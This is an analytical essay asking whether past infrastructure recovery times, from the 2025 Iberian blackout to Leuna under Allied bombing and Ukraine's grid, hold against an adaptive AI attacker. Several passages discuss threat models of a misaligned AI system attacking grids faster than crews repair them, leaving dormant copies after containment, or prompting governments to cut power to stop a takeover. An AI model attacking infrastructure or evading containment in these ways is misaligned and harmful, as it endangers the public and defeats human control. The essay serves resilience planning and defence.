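# Do past infrastructure recovery times hold against an adaptive AI attacker?

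## What past recoveries measure, and the claim in dispute

Electricity, fuel, transport and communications networks all fail from time to time, for reasons such as storms, operator mistakes and computer intrusions. Service has usually returned within hours or days, and within months after the worst disasters. Planners use that record to decide how much diesel a hospital should store or how long a town should be able to manage without outside help.

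Almost all of the record comes from events that did not change in response to the repair. An adaptive attacker observes the defenders' response and changes its next action. If the attacker were an AI system, or people using one, it might strike many sectors together, attack the means of repair, corrupt what engineers use to rebuild, and strike again once power was restored. The claim in dispute is that past recovery times understate how long and difficult recovery from such an attack would be. Someone can accept this claim and still think such an attack very unlikely.

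### Restoration time and full recovery

People use "recovery time" for two quantities that can be very different. Restoration time runs from the loss of a service until a stated share of its users has it back. The share matters because the last few per cent, on remote lines, can take longer than all the rest. Full recovery is the return of lost capacity, spare stocks and safety margins, which usually comes long after users have service again.

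Vermont's experience of Hurricane Irene in 2011 shows how far apart the two recovery times can be. Susan Landau of Tufts University described it in the National Academies' *Recoverability as a First-Class Security Objective* (2018), the proceedings of a workshop on recovering from cyberattacks. By her account, communities were isolated for days or weeks and coped admirably, but the storm had washed away fifteen bridges, and rebuilding them all took years. She was recalling events in a discussion rather than presenting measured data, but the difference in scale is clear.

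That gap matters more against an attacker than against the weather. While it lasts, service looks normal but the network runs without its usual slack. An attacker can time a re-attack (a further attack on a system that operators have restored or are still restoring) for those years, whereas a second storm would arrive then only by chance.

Restoration times are also counted from the loss of service, so they leave out whatever an intruder did before it. That period can be long. Eric Grosse, a consultant who had worked at a large web company, told the same workshop he was surprised that in some sectors 100 days or more can pass between an attack and its detection. His old employer expected to notice a failure within minutes and to recover within minutes of noticing.

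### How operators restart a grid

After a total blackout, a large power station cannot restart on its own, because it needs electricity for its pumps, fans and controls before it can generate any, and it normally draws that electricity from the grid. In a black start, operators begin with the few generators that need no outside supply, often hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with their own starters. One of these generators energises a short stretch of line. The operators connect a few customers to give the generator a load, then use the line to start the next power station.

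The result is an "island", a small isolated grid. Within each island, supply has to match demand from moment to moment, or the frequency drifts and the generators disconnect to avoid damage. Operators also have to watch the voltage, which tends to run high on lightly loaded lines. When two islands are steady, operators synchronize and connect them, repeating the process until the whole grid is rejoined.

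Most of this work is done through control systems, the computers and devices that monitor and operate physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and valves. An operator in a control room can see which breakers are open and close them remotely. Where that fails, field crews drive to the substations and work the switches by hand. They also find and replace broken equipment, which can't be done from a control room.

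The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 went through all these stages. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, describes the sequence in its briefing *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Three groups of generators in Spain, producing about 2,000 megawatts in total, disconnected within twenty seconds. Voltage rose, which caused more generators to disconnect. By 12:33:21 every alternating-current line from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected. Both countries lost their entire national load, 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

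Three hours later Spain had eight black-start islands running. Power Peak Digest, another trade publication, puts the full restoration of Portugal's transmission system at 00:22 and of Spain's at 04:00, or about 11 hours 49 minutes and 15 hours 27 minutes after the collapse. Some black-start attempts failed and some lines tripped repeatedly, and the expert panel later recommended changes to black-start capability, testing, communication and reconnection. The European energy regulator, ACER, in *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain*, credits the connections with France and Morocco, along with hydroelectric plants, with helping the restoration.

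The operators restarted the grid without knowing exactly why it had collapsed. This was a reasonable gamble because a voltage cascade, unlike an attacker, can't deliberately bring the grid down again once it recovers. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the 49-member panel released its factual report in October 2025 and its findings on the root causes in March 2026, almost eleven months after the blackout.

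### Six past recoveries

The events below differ in cause and in what broke. The figures are rounded.

| Event | Cause | Scale | Restoration time | Equipment destroyed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, 2003 | Power lines touching trees, and a failed alarm system | About 50 million people | Hours to four days in the United States; rolling cuts in Ontario for over a week | Little |
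| Hurricane Irene, Vermont, 2011 | Flooding | Communities cut off, fifteen bridges lost | Days or weeks of isolation; years for the bridges | Yes |
| Hurricane Maria, Puerto Rico, 2017 | Hurricane | Nearly all of some 1.5 million electricity customers | About eleven months for the last customers | Yes, across the island |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Ransomware in the company's business computers | Pipeline carrying about 45% of the US East Coast's fuel | Five days to restart, some days more to normal deliveries | No |
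| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Cascade of overvoltage disconnections | More than 50 million people | About 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain | No large-scale loss reported |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Cyberattack on the carmaker's networks | Car production and the firms supplying it | About five weeks to the first phased restart | No |

The six events were chosen for contrast, so an average of them would not be meaningful. The fourth column also measures recovery differently across events. It counts customers reconnected for Puerto Rico, a transmission system back in operation for Iberia, and the first work on the production lines for Jaguar Land Rover. The 50 million figure for Iberia comes from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Still, power came back in hours or days where equipment survived, but took most of a year where a hurricane had wrecked the lines.

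Jaguar Land Rover does not fit the pattern. Nothing physical broke, yet its production stopped for longer than the pipeline or any of the intact power grids was out of service. A firm that has had intruders in its networks cannot simply switch everything back on. Colonial's case is partly similar, because the pipe was sound and the company had shut it down as a precaution.

At the workshop, Richard Danzig of Johns Hopkins University asked Tim Roxey of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation how long a large grid would take to recover from a cyberattack. Roxey said it would generally take a few hours to a few days, depending on the size of the attack and of the grid. He added that this estimate leaves open whether the attackers manage to damage the system as well as switch it off.

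### Four conditions

The claim that the record would mislead can be put as a short argument.

1. A past restoration time carries over to a new event only if, in the new event too, the damage is bounded, the cause has stopped, outside help and spares are available, and operators can trust the systems they restore.
2. An adaptive attacker can break each of these conditions.
3. So past restoration times understate recovery from such an attacker.

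*Bounded damage.* Storms and most faults damage a limited area. Even the Iberian collapse stopped near the French border, because the rest of Europe's grid separated from it. Damage spreads further in a common-mode failure, where many units fail at once from one shared cause, as when the malware NotPetya hit companies in many countries in 2017. An attacker can also choose what to damage. The large power transformers of the high-voltage grid are custom-built and very heavy, with a long lead time (the time from ordering equipment to its delivery). A utility might lose one to lightning by chance, but an attacker may deliberately target several.

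Recovery times from disasters such as hurricanes measure repair after the cause has stopped. Danzig said at the workshop that everyone can tell when a hurricane is over, but when a cyberattack seems to be over, the attacker may only have changed course. Cyberattacks hit Ukraine's grid in 2015 and again in 2016, and Russian missiles and drones have struck it repeatedly since 2022.

A toy calculation shows how delay can grow much faster than the number of attacks. Suppose a restart needs *T* uninterrupted hours, interruptions arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour, and each one forces the operators to start over. The expected time to finish is then (e^(λT) − 1)/λ. With *T* at 16 hours, roughly Spain's figure, one interruption every 16 hours on average stretches the expected restart to about 27 hours, one every 8 hours to about 51, and one every 4 hours to about 214, or nine days.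 The model is crude, because real operators keep much of their progress and real attackers run out of access and weapons.

*Outside help and spares.* Utilities rely on mutual aid, the crews and equipment that unaffected utilities or regions lend to affected ones. This works because disasters are usually local. Spain could draw on France because France still had power. A neighbour that has also lost power, or expects to lose it next, has less to lend.

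*Trust in restored equipment.* After a flood, an engineer may find a breaker ruined but has no reason to suspect it of reporting a false position. After an intrusion, defenders need to remove the attacker's access and code from a system before returning it to service, a step called eradication. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out the order for an AI system outside human control. Containment halts the incident, neutralisation removes the threat, and only then should defenders relax the containment. If they relax it earlier, they are back where they started. All of this work counts towards the restoration time.

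The argument is weakest in its use of the word "can". An attacker who breaks one condition in one place may delay recovery by a day. The conclusion holds in a strong form only if several conditions fail together and stay failed, which takes resources, access and persistence that an attacker may lack. Defenders also adapt. After 2003, Roxey's organisation introduced new standards on vegetation near power lines and on emergency communication, and Danzig thought that detailed logging and machine learning could speed recovery.

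Some past recoveries were also harder than you would expect from the argument. Puerto Rico lost power lines across the whole island, and outside crews could not simply drive there. Jaguar Land Rover could not trust its own computers. So the historical record has some evidence about recoveries in which a condition failed, though seldom several conditions at once, and seldom because an opponent kept attacking.

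### Three kinds of attacker

How long an attacker persists depends a good deal on who or what it is, and "AI attacker" covers three quite different cases.

In the most familiar case, people carry out the attack and use AI to help them write code, find weaknesses or plan. These people choose the targets, need sleep and fear prison. They often stop once they get what they want, as the criminals who extorted a ransom from Colonial did.

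AI agents can also run a campaign on people's behalf. The agents carry out each step and react to the defenders, while people set the aim and can, at least in principle, call it off. Human attention and working hours limit such a campaign less, but it still serves human motives, so it may be possible to deter the people behind it or make a deal with them.

A misaligned system, one pursuing aims that its developers did not intend, would act for itself, so there may be nobody to arrest or bargain with. But it would also run on the infrastructure it attacked, a constraint that human saboteurs lack. Gruetzemacher lists five things that an advanced AI system needs to operate at global scale: data centres, networks, robots, production, and power generation and distribution. A system that blacked out a continent might cut off its own power supply, though he notes that some of the five could be enough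 for it to survive in one locality.

The same dependence gives the defenders a reason to cause outages themselves. In Gruetzemacher's scheme, governments facing the gravest class of deliberate takeover would shut down power and production, accepting catastrophic collateral damage to avoid something worse. Restoration would then have to wait until the threat was judged to be gone, and he warns that a contained system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices. Past blackouts provide no figure for that wait. The scheme is based on hypothetical cases rather than any actual incident of this kind.

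He distinguishes these cases from accidental loss of control, such as when many automated systems interact faster than people can supervise. The cause of such an accident stops once someone disconnects the systems from each other, so past recovery times should be a better guide to it.

### The older dispute over opponents who choose

Risk analysts were arguing about whether storms and accidents can stand in for attacks by an intelligent enemy well before anyone applied the question to AI. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed a Bioterrorism Risk Assessment that ranked 28 pathogens. It used probabilistic risk assessment, a method that originated in the study of nuclear reactor accidents. The analyst draws a tree of events from first cause to final harm, assigns a probability to each branch, and multiplies the probabilities along each path to weight the harm at its end. In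 the 2006 assessment, some branches were decisions by terrorists, such as which target to attack and which pathogen to use, and dozens of experts supplied probabilities for those too.

The department asked for an independent review, and the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) was severe. Some of its criticisms concerned plain mathematical and statistical mistakes, but the relevant one here is that experts had assigned probabilities to terrorists' decisions as they would to an earthquake. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), a commentary by five members of the review committee, illustrates the problem with the attacks of 11 September 2001. It says the method would multiply a small probability for the towers by a small probability for the aircraft and conclude that the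 risk was negligible. That calculation treats the hijackers' plan as random, when they had chosen it deliberately.

The committee wanted models that calculate the attacker's best action instead of taking a guess about it as an input. In one of its proposals, the defender invests in plain view, the attacker responds to what it sees, and the defender then in effect recovers, using whatever those investments have left available.

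*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) criticises the formula in its title, which US agencies used to set priorities for protecting infrastructure. Cox argued that multiplying the three numbers ignores correlations between them, and that the numbers themselves are subjective and ambiguous. He preferred models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and uses those responses to choose a defence.

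Barry Ezell and four colleagues answered in 2010 by defending probabilistic methods. They argued that expected consequences are a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. All probabilities are conditional on what the analyst currently knows, and in that respect they saw no fundamental difference between a terrorist and a natural hazard. This is sensible, because uncertainty about an enemy is still uncertainty, and an analyst who has to divide a budget needs some number.

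Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied with counterexamples. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two because they are well defended and the bottom two because they are unpromising. The two attacks ranked most likely now have probability zero, so the attacker's use of the ranking has made it wrong.

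A longer example does not depend on a leak. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can guard one target heavily, which would save 900,000 of those lives if that target were hit, or guard both lightly, which would save 800,000 at whichever target was hit. The attacker seems certain to choose B, so the standard analysis puts everything into defending B. Suppose, however, that the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't. Guarding only B then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives in expectation, while guarding both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. Guarding only B does worse because the defender planned on the best current estimate and the attacker acted on later information.

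Brown and Cox's example about historical data comes closest to the problem of recovery times. They imagine a record of past attacks by two groups, where the defender can see only the groups' combined total.

| Successful attacks | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Total, as the defender sees it | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

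B succeeds about twice as often as A for either group of attackers, but A looks four times as dangerous in the total because the elite attackers mostly chose it. A defender who strengthens A pushes them towards B, where their success rate roughly doubles.

Ezell disagreed, writing that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know and that toy examples do not prove the critics' own methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that nobody can account for knowledge they do not have, and that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are right about the logic. Ezell's objection about scale still has some force, because an invented table shows that past frequencies can mislead, but not how often or by how much. A better-informed attacker is also not always more dangerous. In the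 two-target example, an attacker who can research both A and B in advance finds in 28% of cases that neither will work, and does not attack.

Applied to recovery times, the critics' objection is that past outages are a biased sample. Storms and equipment faults do not target the places where repair would be slowest, but an attacker can, so the average recovery time after such events may understate how long recovery from an attack would take. Data on past cyberattacks have another problem, which is that they combine attackers with different goals and abilities. If most of those attackers wanted money or could not destroy equipment, the short outages they caused are weak evidence of how quickly a grid would recover against someone determined to keep it down.

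The analogy is limited because Ezell and his critics were arguing over the probability of an attack, which depends entirely on what the attacker chooses. Restoration time also includes work whose duration does not depend on the attacker's strategy, such as the hours a crew needs to replace a line of poles or the time a hydroelectric plant takes to energise the next substation. An attacker changes how often defenders must do that work, in what order and with what resources. Past times for individual steps can therefore remain good evidence even where past total recovery times do not.

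If planners discarded the record of past recoveries altogether, they would depend on predictions about the attacker, which have often been poor too. Latek (2011), in *Optimal Blends of History and Intelligence*, used an antiterrorism case to argue that basing defences on history sometimes works better than basing them on forecasts built from intelligence, because a terrorist organisation's structure keeps changing, which weakens the anticipatory solutions that game theory recommends. Brown and Cox cite research in which experts' forecasts of what nations and political leaders would do were slightly less useful than random guesses. Instead of relying on averages or forecasts, they would have planners ask how operators would cope with the worst disruption that an adversary's capabilities allow, and the answer depends heavily on those capabilities.

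## Repair against repeated physical attack

When an attacker strikes repeatedly, recovery depends on whether repair outpaces new damage, and fairly simple arithmetic shows whether it does. Two long bombing campaigns, against Germany's fuel plants in 1944–45 and Ukraine's grid since 2022, provide real repairs to compare with that arithmetic.

### The arithmetic of repeated damage

Take a single asset, say a substation, that either works or doesn't. Crews repair it at a rate *m*, so a repair takes 1/*m* days on average. The attacker breaks it again at a rate *a*, so it works for 1/*a* days on average before the next attack. The share of time it spends in service, which engineers call its availability, is

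(1/*a*) / (1/*a* + 1/*m*) = *m*/(*a* + *m*).

Suppose a substation takes ten days to repair. If the next attack comes on average 30 days after restoration, the substation is in service 75% of the time. If the next attack comes on average ten days after restoration, it is in service 50% of the time. A table of past restoration times would list ten days in both cases, so it would not show this difference.

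Availability depends only on the ratio of the two rates. With attacks ten days after each restoration, cutting the repair from ten days to five raises availability to 67%, as does keeping the ten-day repair and delaying each attack to 20 days after restoration. Availability never falls to zero while repair continues. Even if the attacker returned one day after every ten-day repair, the substation would run 9% of the time. Damage that can't be repaired from local stock changes *m*. If each attack means a two-year wait for a new large power transformer, one successful attack per year of service reduces availability to 33%.

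Repair crews can only work on so many sites at once, so a utility with many damaged sites has a backlog. If *n* sites are damaged, crews repair *r* a day and the attacker damages *d* more a day, clearing the backlog takes *n*/(*r* − *d*) days. At five repairs a day, a hundred sites take 20 days with no new damage and 100 days with four new losses a day. At five or more losses a day, the crews never finish. Close to that limit, a small increase in damage greatly lengthens the recovery. Going from four losses a day to four and a half doubles the clearing time to 200 days.

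Part of the network can keep working even if the repair backlog never clears, because the attacker has fewer working sites to hit as damage spreads. Suppose a utility has 200 sites and can repair five a day, and an attacker hits each working site once every 20 days on average. With all 200 working, the utility loses ten a day and falls behind. Once only 100 are working, it loses five a day, which the crews can match, so the number of working sites settles at about 100.

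Average availability does not account for timing, which an attacker can choose. A power station that is knocked out once a year and takes four months to repair still runs for two-thirds of the year. But if the attack comes every November, the station is out for the whole winter.

Quick repair may also make attacks less frequent. Chen, Touati and Zhu (2019), in *A Dynamic Game Approach to Strategic Design of Secure and Resilient Infrastructure*, studied a game in which a designer builds a network, an attacker cuts some of its links, and the designer can then rebuild it. The attacker gains from the time the network spends disconnected but bears a cost for each link cut. If the designer is going to rebuild, an attack is worthwhile only if the time until the repair is worth more to the attacker than the cost of cutting the links, so a quick enough repair removes the incentive to attack. When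 cutting links costs little, the incentive is harder to remove, and Chen and colleagues find that the designer then has to spend more on protection beforehand. However, their game has only one attack and one repair, and it assumes an attacker who weighs costs against gains.

### Could AI make reversible damage last?

Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, apply the race between two rates to AI. They start from a common view among strategists that the effects of cyberattacks are temporary because victims can reboot their machines, patch their software and restore their data from backups. They attribute much of this to the human limits of attackers. A team of people can study only so many targets and run only so many campaigns at once, and it needs time to rebuild its tools after using them.

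AI agents could loosen those limits. Bahrami and colleagues expect the "velocity of attack" to rise to machine speed while people still carry out recovery slowly. Once the velocity of attack exceeds the "velocity of recovery", unrepaired damage accumulates, and effects that engineers could have reversed become permanent in practice.

This is the backlog formula with *d* larger than *r*, and its logic is correct. An attacker can keep a system down with repairable damage if it does the damage faster than anyone repairs it.

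Their main illustration is a hypothetical attack on a regional grid. An AI system causes faults at several substations at once, each with different symptoms, and operators struggle to tell whether the cause is mechanical, environmental or malicious. They write that recovering from an intrusion at one substation typically takes days of forensic analysis, inspection and controlled restarting. Recovery from many at once has no established timeline, they add, because nobody has tested it at scale. They argue that for the people without power, a grid held in this state for weeks might as well have been destroyed. If the attack then wrecked extra-high-voltage transformers, replacing them would take 18 months to three years.

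Bahrami and colleagues also claim that the comparison between a cyberattack and a missile strike has become "calculable rather than metaphorical", with AI benchmarks supplying the velocity of attack and measures of infrastructure resilience supplying the velocity of recovery. This goes too far, because the backlog formula works only when *r* and *d* are in the same unit, here sites per day. The benchmarks they use test skills such as reasoning, tool use and understanding code, and the scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so they can't be subtracted from a number of substations per day. A model with a very high score might have no access to any substation, and one with a modest score could do great harm through a single weakness that many substations share. Bahrami and colleagues accept in their conclusion that the framework needs calibrating against particular sectors before planners can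 use it.

Iran's petrol stations provide one real example of re-attack. In October 2021 an operation attributed to Israel disabled about 80% of the country's more than 4,300 stations. In December 2023, after Iran had had two years to strengthen its defences, another disabled about 70% of them. Restoring and hardening the system therefore did not keep the attackers out. But the attacks were 26 months apart, so even if the first recovery had taken a month, the stations would have been in service for about 96% of the time between them. Keeping them out of service would have required a new attack every few weeks. The attackers said they could have disabled every station and chose not to, so the long gap may reflect restraint rather than inability, but the two attacks are still not evidence of a sustained campaign.

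Defenders can also speed up. Bahrami and colleagues grant that defenders can use the same AI tools as attackers to find weaknesses, and then patch them. In a US government competition in 2025, automated systems patched 68% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. Bahrami and colleagues still expect the attacker to keep an advantage for now, because the attacker picks the time and target and needs only one way in, while compliance and procurement rules slow the defenders' use of AI.

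Those are good reasons to expect attackers to get in, but weaker reasons to expect slow recovery. AI might shorten the forensic analysis that takes up much of the recovery from an intrusion, but it can do little to speed up the delivery of a transformer. It would therefore help defenders most where the equipment still works and only the software may be compromised, which is the kind of damage Bahrami and colleagues say AI could make permanent.

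### Germany's synthetic oil plants, 1944–45

The Allied bombing of Germany's fuel industry is an unusually well-documented case of repair under repeated attack. Germany relied on a small group of synthetic fuel plants for most of its liquid fuel and all of its aviation petrol. After the war, American investigators collected the plants' records and questioned their managers. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) presents their findings.

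When the attacks began in May 1944, the plants were making more than 300,000 tons of fuel a month. Output fell to 107,000 tons in June. Bombers had hit every major plant by July, and output fell to 17,000 tons in September. Aviation petrol fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. The Air University History Office's *WWII Allied ‘Oil Plan’ devastates German POL production* reports that German petroleum production had fallen by more than 90% by September.

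The largest plant was at Leuna. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey reconstructed its history almost attack by attack.

| Attacks on Leuna | Production restarted | Output afterwards, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May 1944 | After about 10 days | Partial |
| 28 May | 3 June | 75% in early July |
| 7 July | 9 July | 53% on 19 July |
| 20 July | After 3 days | 35% on 27 July |
| 28 and 29 July, and five more by 7 October | 14 October | 28% by 20 November, despite a small raid on 2 November |
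| Six heavy attacks in November and December, mostly in bad weather | By January | 15% in January, held until near the end of the war |

Restoration times alone overstate how well Leuna recovered during the first 77 days. The plant was idle for only about 21 of them, and restarts got quicker, but output peaked at a lower level after each attack. Crews could restart part of the plant within days, while the rest needed months of work, and they didn't have that long. The plant then produced nothing for 78 days. From the first attack to the end of the war, Leuna averaged 9% of capacity.

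The synthetic rubber works at Hüls gives an idea of how long a full repair took without further bombing. After the Eighth Air Force, the American bomber force based in England, attacked it in June 1943, the works closed for a month, needed three months to get back to 72% of capacity, and returned to full production after seven. Bombers attacked Leuna 22 times in about a year, or once every 16 or 17 days. With a repair time of seven months and that interval between attacks, the availability formula gives about 7%, close to the actual 9%. The match is partly luck, because Hüls made a different product, the attacks varied greatly in weight, and the formula doesn't account for a plant running at half capacity. But it does suggest that the formula should use the time to full recovery rather than the time to restart.

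Germany appointed Edmund Geilenberg to run an emergency programme with overriding priority for labour and materials. He used as many as 350,000 men to repair the plants, disperse production and build new works underground. The repairs brought plants back into partial production remarkably quickly, but the Survey records a saying attributed to the workers: "Today we have finished rebuilding the plants and tomorrow the bombers will come again." Dispersal largely failed because such huge and complicated plants were hard to break up, and the underground works were still incomplete when the war ended.

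The attacks also weakened the defences against later attacks. Fuel shortages cut pilot training. The same plants made nitrogen for explosives, and as supplies ran down, commanders ordered some anti-aircraft crews to fire only at aircraft attacking the site they guarded, and only when sure of a hit. Both formulas treat the attack rate as fixed, but at Leuna and elsewhere a successful attack could make the next one easier.

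Germany's ball-bearing industry recovered when its attacker could not keep returning. Plants around Schweinfurt made roughly half of the country's ball bearings. American bombers struck them in August 1943 and cut September's production to 35% of its earlier level. They struck again in October but lost 62 of 228 aircraft. The air force could not sustain such losses and left Schweinfurt alone for four months. In that time Germany began dispersing the industry, redesigned equipment to use other bearings, and drew on its large stocks. Despite some later attacks, production was back to its old level by the autumn of 1944. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the campaign measurably affected essential war production.

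The two industries differed in more than how often they were attacked. Machine tools often survived when factory roofs collapsed on them, and a firm could move them to another town, which it couldn't do with an oil plant. The oil refineries at Ploesti in Romania are a fairer comparison. The attackers lost many bombers in a single raid in August 1943, which had only limited effects. Deliveries to Germany kept rising until the bombers returned in April 1944, and then fell.

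Keeping up the attacks took great effort. Those on Leuna alone used 6,552 bomber flights and 18,328 tons of bombs, against a smoke screen and the heaviest concentration of anti-aircraft guns in Europe. Over the whole war, only about a fifth of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. An attacker with better aim would have needed fewer bombs, but it would still have had to attack again after repairs.

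### Ukraine's grid since 2022

Russia has attacked Ukraine's power system for much longer than the Allies attacked German oil, and Ukraine has had far more outside help than Germany had. *Vulnerability of multilayer network systems to system-wide lesions* (2025) cites the campaign as an example of attacking a whole system through successive group strikes, since few attackers can damage everything at once. According to the paper, the strikes of 2022–24 led to scheduled blackouts for almost all consumers. *Racing against the next winter* (2026), by the Warsaw research institute OSW, describes prolonged outages in the winter of 2022–23 and the summer of 2024.

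The winter of 2025–26 was the worst yet. Russia stepped up its strikes in October 2025, and between 1 January and 24 February 2026 it launched 300 missiles and more than 7,000 drones at facilities of Ukrenergo, which runs the transmission grid. OSW estimates that the strikes damaged or destroyed about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity over the heating season, more than half of what Ukraine had available before the season began. Some power cuts lasted more than 24 hours, and about 6,000 of Kyiv's roughly 11,000 apartment blocks lost heating for days at a time.

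Even then the grid as a whole kept running. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine restores nearly half of power generation wiped out by Russia* (2026), Ukraine had about 11 gigawatts of generating capacity in January, against a winter peak demand of 18 gigawatts. Connections to neighbouring countries could carry up to about 2.5 more. The total is roughly three-quarters of peak demand. That is a severe shortage, but operators can spread it by cutting customers off in turn. By mid-March, households had no restrictions on some days, and outages after new strikes lasted only a few hours.

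It is less certain how much of the lost capacity Ukraine had rebuilt by the spring. The Kyiv Independent reported on 4 April that Energy Minister Denys Shmyhal said crews had already rebuilt 4 of the 9 gigawatts. OSW also cites Shmyhal for the 4 gigawatts, but as the amount Ukraine planned to repair or rebuild before the next winter. Shmyhal also said that more than 14,000 workers had restored 85% of thermal generation and 66% of hydroelectric plants, which is hard to reconcile with 4 out of 9 gigawatts unless much of the remaining loss was in combined heat and power plants. Wartime officials have reasons to sound confident, and "rebuilt" may include units that run at reduced output, as Leuna's often did.

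If the higher claim is right, Ukraine lost about 1.5 gigawatts a month between October and early April and rebuilt about 0.7, leaving a backlog of 5 gigawatts. At the winter's pace of repair, with no further damage, clearing it would have taken about seven and a half months, until the second half of November, after the next heating season had begun. In his report to parliament on preparations for that winter, the minister said 4.8 gigawatts had been repaired in total (Економічна правда, *Шмигаль звітував у Раді про підготовку України до зими*). If that includes the 4 reported in April, repair had slowed sharply. Strikes had continued, and crews had probably done the easiest work first.

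The speed of repair depended heavily on the weapon. Drones that got through usually carried too little explosive to destroy a large facility, and OSW says crews could repair most of the damage within several to a dozen hours. A facility that took 12 hours to repair and was hit every ten days would be available 95% of the time. Ballistic missiles could do far more damage. At the beginning of February 2026, an attack completely destroyed Kyiv's Darnytska heat and power plant, which had heated about 1,100 apartment blocks. Two months later, it was unclear whether Ukraine could rebuild it in time for winter. Only Patriot interceptors could stop those missiles, and Ukraine was short of them. Air defence therefore also helps repair keep pace with attacks, by reducing the damage that crews have to fix.

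Russian attacks on Ukraine's oil and gas sector prevented lasting repair at one important site without cutting off fuel supplies. Missiles badly damaged the Kremenchuk refinery, the country's only operating one, in April 2022. Russia kept attacking it, and it probably closed for good in June 2025. Motorists could still buy petrol because traders had switched to imports within months of the first attack. Strikes in October 2025 temporarily cut gas production by 40–60%, but output for the whole year was only about 7% lower than in 2024. The annual figure doesn't reflect how much hardship the strikes caused in a cold October, but it does show that the damage was mostly temporary.

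The pattern continued into late 2026. UA.News' *DTEK Set a Record* (2026) reports that DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company, restored power to nearly 8 million households in November, more than in any earlier month of the war. The high total reflects how often the power failed. Nearly 4 million of the reconnections were in the Odesa region, which had only about 2.4 million inhabitants before the invasion, so crews must have reconnected many homes several times. The head of DTEK's network business said that crews had repaired some facilities dozens of times. On 2 December, emergency outages hit Kyiv and parts of the surrounding region.

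Forecasts for the winter of 2026–27 also depend on the rate of attack. UA.News' *Analysts say Ukraine will face an electricity shortage this winter* (2026) summarises scenarios from the DiXi Group, a Ukrainian research centre. With mild weather and no major new losses, Ukraine would be short of electricity for about 8% of the hours between November and March, by at most 2.57 gigawatts. With more intense attacks and new losses, it would be short for 68% of the hours, by up to 5.67 gigawatts. Severe cold would add another gigawatt to the largest shortfall. The first two scenarios differ greatly even though the country and its repair crews are the same, but DiXi's assumptions about Russian strikes may prove wrong.

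Russia can also choose when to strike. OSW warned in the spring that Russia might hold back from large strikes over the summer and hit repaired plants in the autumn, too late to restore them before winter. Months of repair could then provide almost no heat or light in the weeks when people most needed them. But waiting gives Ukraine a summer of uninterrupted work, and by the time Shmyhal reported to parliament, it had finished about 200 protective structures around energy sites.

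Germany and Ukraine both kept making repairs throughout the attacks, and output fell when attacks came faster than crews could rebuild. Neither system stayed completely shut down, but partial output helped Germany less than Ukraine, because a fuel industry at 6% of its former output still left tanks and aircraft stranded. Ukraine could also import electricity and equipment from neighbours that Russia was not bombing, while Germany lost its Romanian oil supply altogether when Soviet troops arrived there in August 1944.

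### An attacker without bombs

The Allies and Russia could destroy heavy equipment from a distance, and they had large industries producing the weapons to do it again. A government that used AI to plan its strikes would still have its missiles, but a criminal group or a misaligned AI system might have no comparable weapons. Cyberattacks can break machinery, and a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a 27-ton generator. But they usually affect software and data, which crews can often restore much faster than they can repair a bombed power station.

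The faster operators repair a system, the sooner an attacker must return to keep it down. If operators could restore a control system in 12 hours, an attacker would have to disable it again an average of about 70 minutes after each restoration to hold it to Leuna's 9%. If each recovery took five weeks, as the first phased restart at Jaguar Land Rover did, the attacker could wait three or four days. An attacker's ability to keep a system down therefore depends much more on how long it takes to make the system trustworthy again after an intrusion than on how fast an AI can write code.

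Repeating an attack is also a different problem for a cyberattacker than for an air force. Bombers can attack the same plant in the same way every fortnight, though they risk being shot down. A cyberattacker doesn't face that risk, but defenders who find the way in can close it. Bahrami and colleagues think AI would overcome this by continually finding new ways in. If they are right, an AI attacker could sustain a faster rate of attack than any human team has. If defenders close the gaps faster than the AI finds them, its attack rate will fall towards zero.

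Russia has had both cyber and physical weapons in Ukraine, and it relied on explosives when it wanted to keep the grid from recovering. Bahrami and colleagues themselves describe its cyberattacks on Ukrainian communications and energy at the start of the 2022 invasion as limited in scale, with quick recovery, and say that later ones generally had little impact. Most of Russia's offensive cyber effort went into gathering intelligence to support missile and drone strikes. Human teams ran the early attacks before capable AI agents existed, so their failure does not settle what such agents could do.

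## Strikes on many sectors and regions at once

The repair calculations so far used a fixed number of crews for each utility, but mutual aid can add more within days. An attack on many regions at once could stop that help, and an attack on many sectors could leave the crews without telephones, diesel or passable roads.

### Borrowed crews

After Hurricane Helene hit the south-eastern United States in September 2024, utilities assembled about 50,000 workers from some 40 states and Canada to restore power. Hurricane Milton struck Florida thirteen days later, and utilities assembled a similar number there while crews were still rebuilding lines in western North Carolina. Utilities coped with two large disasters in two weeks through mutual aid, but most of the continent's utilities had suffered no damage from either.

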